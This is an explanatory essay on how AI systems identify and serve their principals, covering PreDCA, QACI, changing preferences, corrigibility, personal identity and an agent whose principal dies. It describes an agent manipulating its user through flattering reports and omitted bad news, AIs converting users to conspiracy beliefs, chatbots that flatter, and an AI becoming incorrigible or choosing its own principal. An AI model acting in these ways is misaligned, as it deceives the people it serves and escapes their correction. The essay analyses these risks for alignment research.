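Let G be the AI and H another agent in some hypothetical world. H is a precursor of G if there is some policy σ such that, had H followed σ, G's source code would never have run.

Suppose a programmer wrote Ana's agent solely for her company. Ana could have refused to commission it, so she is a precursor. A person can qualify without having built the agent or even heard of it. The programmer's parents are precursors too, and so is Ben if he could have burned down the server room the night before. Kosoy acknowledges that the definition may include every human who ever lived, "and maybe some hominids".

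When software is shared, the definition can exclude the people it should identify. If a thousand companies run the same code, it would have run even if Ana had refused, so she isn't a precursor, although the engineers who wrote it are. Designers could count Ana's settings and keys as part of the code, which would make each installation a separate AI. But then their decision about what counts as part of the AI would also determine whom it serves.

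The definition also has trouble with a hypothesis so detailed that Ana is certain to create the agent. To test whether she is a precursor, the AI has to ask what would have happened if she hadn't created it, which contradicts the hypothesis. A reader asked why the AI couldn't imagine her doing something else. Kosoy replied that her theory gives such a question a clear meaning only when the hypothesis leaves open what Ana does.

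A hypothesis that leaves completely open whether Ana creates the agent causes a different problem. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the AI judges each plan by the worst of them. The worst case may be a world without the agent, which limits how well any plan can do and may in effect rule the hypothesis out.

Kosoy's fix is to ask the question about slightly vaguer versions of the detailed hypothesis, such as one that leaves open whether Ana commissions the agent. Even so, the first of the main concerns she listed about PreDCA was that the definition of precursors might have "major conceptual holes".

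### The nearest precursor

To make the AI serve its user rather than most of humanity, Kosoy added a measure of closeness, based on how much the AI and H influence each other. The AI's influence on H depends on how much someone could learn about a random action by the AI from what H observes afterwards. The same test with the roles reversed measures H's influence on the AI.

The AI then looks for agents whom its output can reach and who can affect its input in return, all within a time t of its start. If t is a few seconds, only Ana at the keyboard qualifies. If t is ten minutes, Ben may qualify too, if Ana walks down the corridor to ask his opinion. Her mother might not qualify until the weekend. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor who qualifies at the smallest t. The dolphin from the discussion of Armstrong's post does not qualify, because it never sees the AI's replies.

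Kosoy later described a set-up that would make the user easy to identify. The AI starts up in a room with one person. It watches her through a camera, and she can read everything it puts on a screen. No other agent has such a quick and close exchange with the AI early in its history. Kosoy warns that having anyone else in the room would risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter and merges with him.

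If the user only had to be close, and not also a precursor, the AI could build a robot that answered within a microsecond and, as Kosoy points out, "make it the nominal 'user'".

This method effectively makes the operator at activation the AI's principal, but identifies that person by a causal test instead of a login. If Ben is the one in the room when the AI is activated, it serves Ben, however he got the key.

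### Why the AI cannot make itself a new precursor

Suppose Ana's agent could build Carl, a robot that approves everything. Carl will exist only if the agent decides to build him. When the agent lists the programs running in a hypothetical world, it doesn't assume any particular decision of its own, so Carl is not on the list and cannot be a precursor. More simply, the agent's code has already run by the time Carl exists, so he can do nothing to undo that.

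Kosoy applies the same reasoning to people whom the AI has changed. If the AI drugs Ana, or talks her into wanting less, only the earlier Ana counts as a precursor. The 2023 version makes this explicit. The AI finds the point at which it began to influence the user, and serves her as she was before then. Kosoy's theory treats a person as a program, so the AI can still consider what the earlier Ana would do in situations she never faced. This is time-fixed designation in both senses, since it fixes both the choice of person and the person's wishes at a particular time.

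Ben gains nothing by stealing the password after activation. But he also doesn't become the user if Ana properly appoints him, and the agent will work for him only as far as the earlier Ana would have wanted.

The protection also covers only one AI at a time. If the agent manipulates Ben and he then commissions its replacement, the manipulated Ben is a precursor of the new agent. If a company replaces its agents every few months, each one could influence the people its successor will serve.

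### The fixed past and rigid designation

"My nearest precursor" is a description that the AI applies afresh in each hypothetical world. In one world it picks out Ana, and in another it picks out someone at a rival firm. PreDCA is therefore not rigid designation, even though it also stops the AI from choosing its principal. The two properties can occur separately:

| How the AI identifies its principal | Rigid? | Can the AI affect who it is? |
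|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Yes | No |
| "My nearest precursor" | No | No |
| "The operator on 1 March", kept as a fixed reference | Yes | Yes, until 1 March |
| "Whoever controls the account" | No | Yes |

In the two safe cases, nothing the AI does can change who its principal is, so the choice is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. PreDCA protects against such influence because the AI cannot change its past. The AI may learn from the contract that Ana commissioned it, but burning the contract would not give it a different creator.

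Designers could make the description rigid with Kaplan's "Dthat", but this would add little. The term would refer to the same principal when the AI considered how things might have gone. But if the AI is unsure who created it, it is unsure which world is actual, and the rigid term refers to whoever fits the description in the actual world. If a simulator created the AI, the term would refer to the simulator.

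An AI's causal history may also depend on the policy it chooses, because people often decide whether to build an AI by predicting how it will behave. Suppose Ana would commission the agent only if she expected it to be thrifty, while Ben would do so only if he expected it to be generous with bonuses. If the agent assumes that its maker predicted its policy, it might reason that its choice of policy determines which of them created it. Kosoy's theory is meant to handle decisions that others have predicted, and she suggests that such predictions could sometimes help the AI detect its precursors. The argument about Carl doesn't cover this case, because Ana and Ben both exist whatever the agent does.

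### Simulators as creators

Kosoy's concern about simulations comes from an argument by Paul Christiano. An AI that weighs many hypotheses may give some weight to one in which powerful beings are simulating it to influence what it does. Their simulation would match everything the AI had seen so far, and might differ from the real world only when the AI faced a decision that mattered to them.

These simulators are precursors in the full sense, since they could have chosen not to run the simulation. Without the third step of PreDCA, the AI would give weight to their wishes. That step excludes simulators through a separate rule about which kinds of agent are acceptable as principals. The rule doesn't depend on evidence against the hypothesis, so the AI would ignore the hypothesis even if it were true.

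That rule needs a classifier, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one, since that would require knowledge from outside computer science. A critic argued that even a good model of human thinking would not help much, because simulators could make themselves resemble humans as closely as necessary. Human simulators, such as our descendants, would pass the test without having to imitate humans.

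Kosoy later told the critic that she no longer thought a model of human thinking was necessary, because the search for the user could serve most of the same purpose. Any agent that interacts with the AI quickly enough counts as a user, and the AI discards every hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user. The critic suggested that a simulator could slow down its simulation to react to the AI faster than the simulated Ana does. But then the simulator and Ana would both count as users, and the AI would discard the hypothesis.

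The critic then asked whether the simulator could also make Ana too slow to qualify. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including Ana's responses to it, so the simulator can't slow her down much without revealing the simulation. She was more worried about a simulation whose copy of Ana is good enough to fool the AI but too crude to register as an agent. The AI might then have to accept rough copies as users.

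Kosoy also hopes to prove that the AI would accept a simulation hypothesis only if its user would too. In the example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Alice and Bob watch each other closely. Anyone who simulates Alice's experience must also simulate Bob, so Bob has as much reason as Alice to think he is in that simulation. Kosoy conjectures that two agents of the kind her theory describes will reach similar beliefs if they have similar starting assumptions and mostly the same evidence. If the two agents are the AI and its user, Ana, then Ana would endorse the beliefs the AI acts on.

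This remains a conjecture, and Kosoy grants that it is unclear whether humans are agents of the right kind. A proof might also require the two agents to want similar things, which would make the argument circular, since the purpose is to ensure the AI wants what Ana wants.

The critic doubted that any human-made procedure could rule out so many kinds of attack. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols resist every attack within their assumptions, even though the number of possible attacks is vast.

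In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of her notes, Kosoy considers giving the AI an "atheist prior", a set of starting assumptions that excludes simulations. Researchers would first study which simple laws of physics produce intelligent life, what such beings want and what resources they have. She expects this to be very difficult in practice.

### An AI that stops deferring

Kosoy also acknowledges the protocol's inherent "incorrigibility". Once the AI is confident that it has found the right precursors and worked out what they want, it will defer to its users only as far as those wishes require. If Ana tells it to stop, it will stop only if stopping serves the wishes it has attributed to her, so she might be unable to correct a mistake about what she wants.

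She replies partly that corrigibility is too vague a concept to be sure there is a problem to solve. In 2023 she called it "not especially natural", and therefore hard to formalise and build. She also hopes that better tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would reveal a mistake before it mattered, and she would combine PreDCA with what she calls the Hippocratic principle, which is meant to prevent the AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance.

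These replies don't restore the ability to correct the AI while it runs. Ana, or whoever inspects the AI for her, would have to find the mistake before the AI became too confident to accept correction.

### From PreDCA to computational superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had developed PreDCA into "physicalist superimitation", which she has since renamed computational superimitation, or COSI. Superimitating someone means pursuing their goals much more effectively than they do. In the simplest version, the AI identifies every agent in each hypothetical world and keeps only the hypotheses in which exactly one of them is the user. It then infers the user's goals and chooses the policy with the best expected result across the remaining hypotheses. In a refinement, the possible users bargain with one another over the policy.

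Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader". In a note, she speculates that the AI itself could arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation, which would bring back something like PreDCA's long list of precursors.

The theory behind PreDCA has also changed. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which introduced the theory, Kosoy wrote that PreDCA "critically depends" on it. She thought the strongest objection was that the theory seemed to conflict with human preferences. It could give a computation positive value but never negative value, so an AI using it could not represent Ana's wish that some kind of suffering should not exist. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction with new definitions.

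The alignment protocol itself is much less developed. In 2023, Kosoy described it as an informal model. She planned to complete most of the general theory of agents first, then study simplified mathematical versions of the protocol and gradually make their assumptions more realistic before building anything.

Reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagreed about its prospects. One thought the agenda was underrated, because automated alignment researchers will need problems to work on and Kosoy's problems are good candidates. Another replied that safety work on idealised agents was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research. Kosoy's spouse, who disclosed the relationship, thought some variant of superimitation could eventually work, but valued it mainly as a proof of concept and expected better ideas to follow. The agenda still had more open problems than researchers,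 and in January 2026 Kosoy invited applications for mentorship.

Commenting on *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, Kosoy wrote that she and the research group CORAL hope to build superintelligence on COSI or a successor to it. They would first want a much more developed theory and tests of its assumptions, both on paper and in small models. They would go ahead only if other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She would support a global moratorium that also bound her own group, but without one she would not wait for an academic consensus. If they built it as the 2023 text describes, it would matter a great deal who was present when it started.

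### Finding the principal through a file

Tamsin Leake took inspiration from PreDCA but doubted that its mathematics would reliably capture the right part of the user's mind. Leake's alternative, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses a piece of data to locate a person, who is then asked what the AI should do.

Suppose Ana is the user. Before the AI starts, a simple program fills a file on her computer with a gigabyte of random data, called the question. Ana thinks for a day and saves her answer in a second file. The AI then starts, and its goal is whatever Ana *would* have answered if the question had been "what should the utility function be?", so her real answer hardly matters. The random data lets the AI identify that computer on that day, because those exact bits are very unlikely to appear anywhere else by chance.

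A day is too short to work out what a superintelligent AI should want, so the imagined Ana can answer by asking for another imagined day, in which the question file contains her notes so far. She can repeat this as often as necessary.

In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson express this mathematically. The AI considers pairs of programs, one that extracts the data from a complete description of the world and one that replaces it with other data of the same length. It favours simple, fast programs. If the data appears at several moments, the AI takes the closest in time, so that attackers can't redirect the pointer by making their own copies. Each answer must also carry a digital signature that the AI could not compute itself, which guards against answers that Ana never wrote.

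In QACI, Ana writes down what she thinks the AI should do, so QACI doesn't require a definition of agency or a way to infer goals from behaviour. Like PreDCA, it relies on a past that the AI can't change. It also identifies its principal by a description, roughly "whoever answers this file", so if Ben is using Ana's computer that day, the AI will consult an imagined Ben.

Simulators are a problem here too. A reader objected that in a large enough universe, aliens somewhere are faking the whole scenario for every possible string of data. Leake wasn't confident that the design could resist such simulators, and suggested that cryptography might tie the answer more closely to the real user.

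The same reader pointed out that many things can go wrong in millions of imagined days. Ana might be hit by a truck on a walk, or drop a cup on the keyboard and save nonsense as her answer. Leake proposed asking a thousand imagined Anas slightly different versions of each question and filtering out the failures. But someone in an imagined day might also build a hostile AI, which could realise it was in an imagined day and write the answer file itself. Leake conceded that the thousand Anas probably wouldn't prevent this, because such an AI could take control of them too. The real AI would then serve a hostile AI that had taken over Ana's role only in an imagined history.

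## A fixed person who changes

An agent that serves only Ana gains nothing by installing Ben, but it can still make its job easier by changing Ana. Suppose it writes her weekly reports. Over a year it could leave out bad news, praise her whenever she approves something quickly, and persuade her that the accounts need hardly any attention. Ana would then rate the result at 10, though when she set the agent up she would have rated it at −20. If the agent doesn't try to change her, she rates the result at 6.

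These are the same numbers as in Ben's case. The instruction "serve Ana" does not settle which of them count, because the name "Ana" rigidly refers to the same woman throughout but does not fix her opinions. Reshaping her scores 10 by the attitudes she will end up with, and leaving her alone scores 6. If the agent instead uses the attitudes she has when it decides, reshaping her scores −20 and leaving her alone still scores 6.

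Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which the AI's actions can change a person's reward function as well as the world. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and rates the first showing at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later showing at 100. An AI that scores each moment by Bob's attitude at that moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

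Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple models in which a person has two possible sets of attitudes and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the change would make the person more satisfied, on average over the long run, than they could be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Carroll and colleagues think existing systems have incentives of this kind. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to judging each moment by the user's attitude at that moment. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers come close to counting only the final attitude, which may help explain why they flatter users.

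### Fixing the moment as well

Designers can remove the 10 from the calculation by fixing the date of the wishes the agent serves. If the agent serves Ana's wishes as they stood at activation, it gains nothing from her later approval.

The drawback is that the agent also ignores her when she sincerely changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. The agent may also resist a change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, and he later drifts away from those beliefs, the plan that best satisfies his original wishes is to convert him back. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist,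 he will ask to stay one.

Even when the date is fixed, the agent may change the person it serves. In another of the examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. Although the AI doesn't aim to change his attitudes, living as a poet turns him against poetry. The AI still serves his earlier ambition, so it keeps him writing even though he is miserable.

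So a designer faces a dilemma. If Ana's later attitudes count, the agent can gain by producing them. If they don't, the agent has no reason to listen when she reconsiders.

One compromise is for the agent to follow the wishes Ana has at the time of each decision, as the current-occupant rule does with operators. The agent then has no reason to make her easier to please, and it follows her when she changes her mind. But her present wishes may include wishes about what she will be like later. If she wishes on Monday that she liked exercise, an agent that serves only Monday's wishes has a reason to manipulate her into liking it by Tuesday. And if the agent changes her by accident, it will serve the changed Ana from then on, just as the current-occupant rule leaves Ben in place if he became the operator by accident.

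### Choosing which attitudes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, and find a flaw in each.

| Attitudes that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ana's at each moment | The agent reshapes her, as the AI did Bob |
| Ana's at the end | The agent reshapes her with even less restraint, because her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Ana's at the start | The agent entrenches them, or changes her as a side effect |
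| Those she would have had without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them, and may still change her as a side effect |
| Ana's at each moment, provided the agent doesn't alter how they develop | The agent can do very little |
| Ana's now, with no planning beyond the next step | The agent is less capable, and can still influence her within that step |
| One privileged set, such as what she would want if fully informed | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it may still turn her against it |
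| Every set she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

An AI that plans far ahead has a motive to manipulate Ana slowly. Looking only one step ahead seems to remove that motive, but it also makes the AI ignore later harm. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a short-sighted system chooses a misleading headline because it gets a click now, while a more far-sighted one avoids it because the user would later lose trust. The right planning horizon therefore depends on the case.

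An agent could follow the attitudes Ana would have had without it, which resembles the envelope repair from the work on rigging. But without the agent, Ana might have become an alcoholic, and an agent that follows those attitudes has no mandate to help the real Ana do better.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, under which an action is acceptable only if every version of Ana that could come about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This blocks the reshaping plan, since the original Ana prefers 6 to −20. It also gives a veto to versions of her that nobody would want to consult, including any the agent could create by manipulation. In Bob's case, only inaction is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for a person who changes, though they are somewhat reassured that people manage to help each other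 acceptably without one.

A designer could combine the versions instead of choosing one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes an AI that can change its own goal, aiming for the highest expected satisfaction across its present and future goals. Suppose Ana's agent gives equal weight to her attitudes before and after it reshapes her. Reshaping her is then worth (−20 + 10) ÷ 2 = −5, so the agent leaves her alone. But if it can push her further, until she rates the result at 40, reshaping her is worth 10, so it goes ahead. Goldstein sees a similar danger and suggests, among other remedies, a penalty for "utility sweetening", which is roughly a switch to goals that are easier to satisfy. In Ana's case, the penalty would have to make an exception for a sincere decision to want less.

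Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to limit how. Their system may pursue its estimate of a person's well-being only within certain constraints. One is that the person must endorse the outcome at the end, which the reshaped Ana happily does. Another caps the agent's influence. For each time t, they measure

D(t) = the distance between Ana's average expected preferences at t with the agent, and at t under a baseline.

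The sum of D(t) over time must stay within a budget, and no single D(t) may exceed a limit.

A small enough budget would stop the year of flattering reports. It would also stop the agent from telling Ana that her bank is about to fail, if that news changed what she wanted as much as the flattering reports would. Because the measure compares averages, it has the same gap as unriggable learning. An agent could toss a coin and make Ana far more cautious or far less cautious depending on the result. Her average caution would stay the same, so D(t) would be zero.

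Kanwal and Tran have another constraint that distinguishes the bank from the flattery to some extent, since it forbids the system from increasing errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences. They also want a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what that person wants. The hardest choice is the baseline. For a teaching program it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching, and Kanwal and Tran grant that "no intervention" is a poor standard for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Picking a baseline means deciding which changes in a person are improvements, and they admit that this is a moral judgement.

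### Counsel and manipulation

Most of these proposals would work much better if designers could distinguish a change Ana arrived at properly from one the agent induced. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can define the difference precisely.

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people ordinarily treat a person's will as if nothing caused it. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we trace the press to Bob's will and say he manipulated them. But everybody's wishes have earlier causes, such as hunger, upbringing and last night's conversation, so an accurate account of why Ana decided something never reaches a point where other influences stop and her will begins. People also tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they dislike.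 Byrnes therefore expects the idea to restrain an AI less as the AI gets better at predicting people.

Byrnes considers several repairs. Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, suggested as a stopgap that designers penalise the AI for any change in a person's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing, but he acknowledged that this would also discourage good advice. Byrnes prefers the idea of an AI that gives Ana information without caring what she then decides, because it fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation. But he rejects it because he thinks an AI can't explain anything difficult without caring whether she understands, and what she understands affects what she wants. He thinks it is no safer to let the AI learn from people which kinds of influence are acceptable, since an AI with its own goals could slowly shift their standards.

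Commenters on the essay objected that there are clear cases. One pointed out that deception can be defined without a mysterious free will. A deceives B when A tells B falsehoods or half-truths and B predictably acts on the resulting false beliefs in a way that serves A's ends. That definition covers the omission of bad news from Ana's reports, but not the praise, which may be sincere.

Another commenter appealed to consent, since people agree to therapy and coaching knowing that these may change them. Someone replied that some of them later feel their therapist manipulated them. Someone also suggested that Ana tell the agent to report anything she might regard as manipulative, so that she can decide the doubtful cases herself. A critic answered that an agent with a strong enough stake in the outcome would find methods that don't trouble her, or steer her away from asking. Whether the critic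 is right depends on whether the agent aims to follow her instruction or treats it as an obstacle.

Researchers who study real conversations need a way to tell distorted values from legitimate development, even without a settled definition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots may disempower their users, includes working criteria. Signs of distortion include a user who feels "talked into" a moral position, or who adopts the AI's view wholesale and later rejects it. Signs of development include pushing back, feeling clearer afterwards, and speaking of the conclusion as one's own decision. A distortion counts only if the user connects their regret to the AI's influence.

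These are sensible tests for a transcript, but they detect only manipulation that has partly failed. After her year of reports, Ana feels no regret and says she decided for herself. As Byrnes notes, someone who has been completely brainwashed is glad of it in hindsight, so we should judge beforehand whether an influence is good.

The distinction matters for honest systems too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes moral preferences that shift over time and argues that an AI will lose its user's trust if it misses legitimate changes. A designer can give recent answers more weight if the change is legitimate, but should use methods that are robust to noise if the answers merely fluctuate. To choose, the designer needs to know why the answers changed, which may not be clear from the answers alone.

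Judging beforehand suggests a partial way out of the dilemma. Ana's earlier self could decide which methods the agent may use to influence her, while her later self decides what to conclude. At activation she might approve full figures and blunt advice, and forbid flattery and omissions. If the figures then persuade her to move the reserve, the agent moves it, even though her earlier self would have been appalled. This separates the good year from the bad one without a general definition of manipulation. It is less reliable over a long period, because Ana must also be able to revise the list of methods. She might approve a warmer tone in March, shorter reports in June, and eventually something the original Ana would have refused, which is the gradual drift Byrnes worries about.

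### Apples, then oranges

Corrigible agents face a small version of the dilemma whenever someone changes an order. Suppose Ana tells the agent on Monday to buy apples for the office every week, then tells it on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. Everyone expects the agent to buy oranges, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why it should follow the later order.

Knowledge shouldn't determine which of Ana's orders has authority. She usually knows more on Tuesday than she did on Monday, but people also forget things, and if knowledge conferred authority, the agent could refuse today's order on the grounds that Ana will know even more next month. The agent also shouldn't answer only to the present Ana on the grounds that only she exists. Every order is in the past by the time the agent carries it out, so such an agent would never do anything. The agent shouldn't simply guess whether Ana still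 endorses an order either, because an agent that trusts its own estimate of her wishes may decide that it no longer needs her orders.

Lawyers have a maxim that a later law repeals an earlier one where the two conflict. A common justification is that the legislature knew about the earlier law and meant to replace it. The same reasoning fits most orders, though on Monday Ana also knew that she might change her mind, and she could have told the agent not to listen if she did.

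Part of the difficulty is that "the principal" can mean three things:

- a person who lasts through time, such as Ana;
- a moving point in her life, such as Ana as she was 24 hours before the agent acts;
- a fixed point in her life, such as Ana at noon on 1 January 2026.

An agent that serves the fixed point can't be corrected afterward. Nobody could even shut it down unless Ana had provided for that by noon. An agent that serves the moving point eventually serves every version of her, but there is no obvious reason to prefer 24 hours to 24 minutes. Corrigibility seems to require serving the lasting person, but that leaves several possible policies for weighing the different things she asks for over the years.

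| How the agent weighs orders | What it buys | Can Ana correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later orders override earlier ones | Oranges | Yes |
| Each order takes effect after a delay | Apples until the delay is over, then oranges | Yes, unless the delay is extreme |
| Yesterday's orders come first | Apples on Tuesday, oranges from Wednesday | Yes, though the same policy with a gap of centuries would be useless |
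| All orders have equal weight | Neither has priority | Only by repeating herself |
| Earlier orders override later ones | Apples | No |

Giving all of a person's answers equal weight works badly when her preferences change. Suppose the agent asks Ana every day for a year which fruit to buy. She answers "apples" for 364 days, but on the last day the price of apples soars and she answers "oranges". She would have to repeat the new answer another 364 times before it had a majority.

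An agent can respond with some delay and still be corrigible, so nothing in the table makes the present moment special. But the agent must preserve Ana's power to correct it, so a later order must eventually override a conflicting earlier one.

A delay can even be useful. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If the AI always follows her latest order immediately, her ban has no effect, but if it always follows the earlier one, she can never lift the ban. If she agrees in advance that lifting the ban takes a day, she can restrain herself and still change her mind. Ana could protect the reserve in the same way, by requiring two days between an order to move it and the transfer.

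But keeping the power to correct the agent is not enough to protect Ana from being reshaped. After the year of reports, she can still overrule the agent at any time but no longer wants to.

### Whether it is still Ana

So far, everyone has agreed that the woman at the end of the year is Ana, however much she has changed, but in some cases even that is in doubt. Carroll and colleagues adapted the story of the poet from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is also the best-known modern argument against the idea that being the same person is what matters.

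Parfit imagines a young Russian who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving it away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who asks as somebody other than the husband she promised. An agent in the wife's position has an argument for time-fixed designation that doesn't depend on manipulation. The Russian asked in advance to be treated this way. Without such a request, the argument is dangerous for an agent to accept, because any change of mind could count as the arrival of a new person.

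With dementia, the body and the legal person stay the same while memory and understanding fail. Suppose Ana, seriously confused, tells the agent to send the reserve to a stranger who telephoned her. Under the latest-order policy, the agent sends it. Serving Ana as she was at activation protects the money, but it also overrides her about lunch and music, where her present wishes seem to be what matters. Kanwal and Tran mention a better tool from medical ethics, which is to ask whether a patient has the capacity to consent. This separates autonomous preferences from those that arise from coercion or illness. Capacity can vary with the decision, so Ana may be able to choose her lunch but not a bank. The agent itself shouldn't judge her capacity, because the power to declare her incapable would give it an easy way to escape correction.

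Humans can't yet be duplicated, but suppose a machine makes two exact copies of Ana and destroys the original. Both remember setting up the agent, and both know the password. They can't both be identical to Ana, since they are two people, and neither has the better claim. Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters is not identity but continuity of memory, intention and character, which someone can have with two later people at once. For an agent, this means that "serve Ana" no longer picks out one person to obey. If the agent serves both copies, its principal is a group, and under the latest-order policy the result depends on who speaks last. If four of five copies ask for apples and then the fifth asks for oranges, the agent buys oranges, though it would have bought apples if the fifth had spoken first.

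In gradual replacement, there is only one candidate for being the original person. Suppose surgeons replace Ana's brain a little at a time, and her memories and values shift slightly with each operation until nothing of the original remains. No single operation seems to turn her into someone else. Parfit held that in the middle of such a series, the question whether she is still the same person may have no answer beyond the facts about what has changed. A program that has to grant or refuse access needs an answer anyway, so its designers must choose a threshold. An agent that can influence the changes could then keep each one below that threshold. This is a reason to measure the total distance from the original Ana as well as the size of each step.

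### When "Prince" stops being clear

In a thought experiment about corrigibility, an AI called Cora discovers this kind of problem for herself. Her only aim is to keep her principal, a man called Prince, able to correct her mistakes. While thinking about what a person is, she notices that her single idea of him has become several: his pattern, the physical thing that embodies it, his continuity over time, his social and legal identities, his values, his memories and his idea of himself. Both "what Prince wants" and his power to correct her have become ambiguous.

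Cora treats her confusion as a sign that something may be wrong with her and alerts Prince as soon as she can, though she is tempted to adopt whichever reading seems most natural to her. Meanwhile she stays as close as she can to a conservative version of the old idea. When Prince tells her that he doesn't understand the distinctions, she offers to write down her thoughts and then shut down, so that she doesn't accidentally steer him to a mistaken answer or give power to the wrong "Prince".

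Cora's caution works because every reading still picks out the same man, so she knows whom to alert. If Ana has two copies, the agent could alert both, do only what both ask for, and stop if either asks. If the person it alerts has dementia, that person may be unable to help. After a year of misleading reports, the agent would probably not alert anyone, because every reading still picks out Ana and she is satisfied.

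## Death, absence and authorised successors

Suppose Ana dies on a Thursday night. Her agent runs on a computer in the office and works from standing orders. It pays the company's staff at the end of each month, and every Friday it pays the nurse who looks after Ana's father. It pays the nurse the next morning because it receives no notice of Ana's death until Monday.

A strict fixed-person rule forbids an AI from taking a new principal when its own dies or is absent. The AI can keep following the principal's old orders, guess what the principal would want now, or stop.

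### When nobody can give the next order

If the agent obeys Ana's old orders, the nurse stays employed. But Ana can't issue new orders, so an agent that always follows her latest one will follow it indefinitely. It will keep paying the nurse even if Ana's father moves into a care home.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a system designed to make such obedience permanent. It is a work of speculative design, which explores a possible technology by specifying it in detail. A person drafts a will with an AI interviewer, and after her death an agent with its own funds carries it out indefinitely. The agent runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single party can switch off. No relative or court could rewrite the will, and people could end the agent only by a procedure the dead person had approved. Visitors to the project's website,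 one of whom asked for an agent that would retouch their social media photos forever, can draft and rehearse such wills, though none takes effect.

Hu and Long also give a good argument against the idea. Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we have *The Trial* because Brod refused, where a faithful agent would have obeyed. Trustees and courts can adapt a dead person's instructions to new circumstances, and common-law judges limited how long a trust could last because they feared rule by the dead.

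After Ana's death, an agent could handle her father's move by guessing what she would want. If it has read her mail for years, it may even guess better than her executor. But nobody can now correct a bad guess, as Ana could when she was alive. An agent with any goal of its own could attribute to her whatever wishes served that goal.

Stopping avoids both problems and is easy to check. But then nobody pays the nurse, and this harms Ana's father, who never gave the agent an instruction. The staff also go unpaid. An agent that orders somebody's insulin could kill them by stopping. The better an agent has worked, the more people will have come to rely on it, and the more harm it does by stopping.

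If the agent found a new principal, payments would continue and someone could correct the agent. But the agent would be choosing its own boss, which the fixed-person rule was supposed to prevent, and it could choose someone very easy to please, such as the nurse.

### Cora without Prince

Max Harms answers the question in his corrigibility proposal, CAST ("Corrigibility as Singular Target"), with more stories about Cora and her principal, Prince.

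If Prince dies unexpectedly, Cora quickly writes a note explaining that she no longer has a principal, in case she is mistaken about his death. She finishes any order she was carrying out in the normal, straightforward way, then makes herself inactive. If Prince told her to destroy herself when he died, she does that instead, and if he appointed a successor or a temporary stand-in, she becomes corrigible to that person. She does the same if he has been missing for a long time without explanation, because she is wary of being active when he might be dead.

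This is mostly the policy of stopping, with exceptions that make it less disruptive. An agent that finishes a transfer it has begun causes fewer problems than one that stops halfway. Cora never picks her own successor, because only Prince can appoint one.

The exception for unfinished orders is clear for buying bread but not for paying the nurse, because "Pay her every Friday" has no last step. On a generous reading, Cora would go on paying forever. A designer could add a grace period of, say, four payments, and have the agent warn everyone who depends on it. The designer would also need to set how long an unexplained absence can last before the agent stops. A limit of a week would let anyone who can cut Ana off from the internet for that long shut down her agent, but with a limit of a year, the agent might keep acting for her for most of a year after her death.

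Cora illustrates how Harms wants an AI to behave, but nobody has yet shown how to train such an AI. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) lists training methods and tests, including tests with ambiguous authority, but reports no results. Harms has discarded his mathematical definition of corrigibility after finding that it would reward an AI for ruining the world. In an interview that Wilbin summarises, Harms called the agenda "extremely dangerous" and said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

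### What agency law does about death

Human agents often outlive their principals, so lawyers have long had rules for it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American common law, states that an individual principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of the death. For someone dealing with the agent, such as a bank, the authority ends when that party has notice. Under this rule, the agent had authority to pay the nurse on the first Friday but not on the second.

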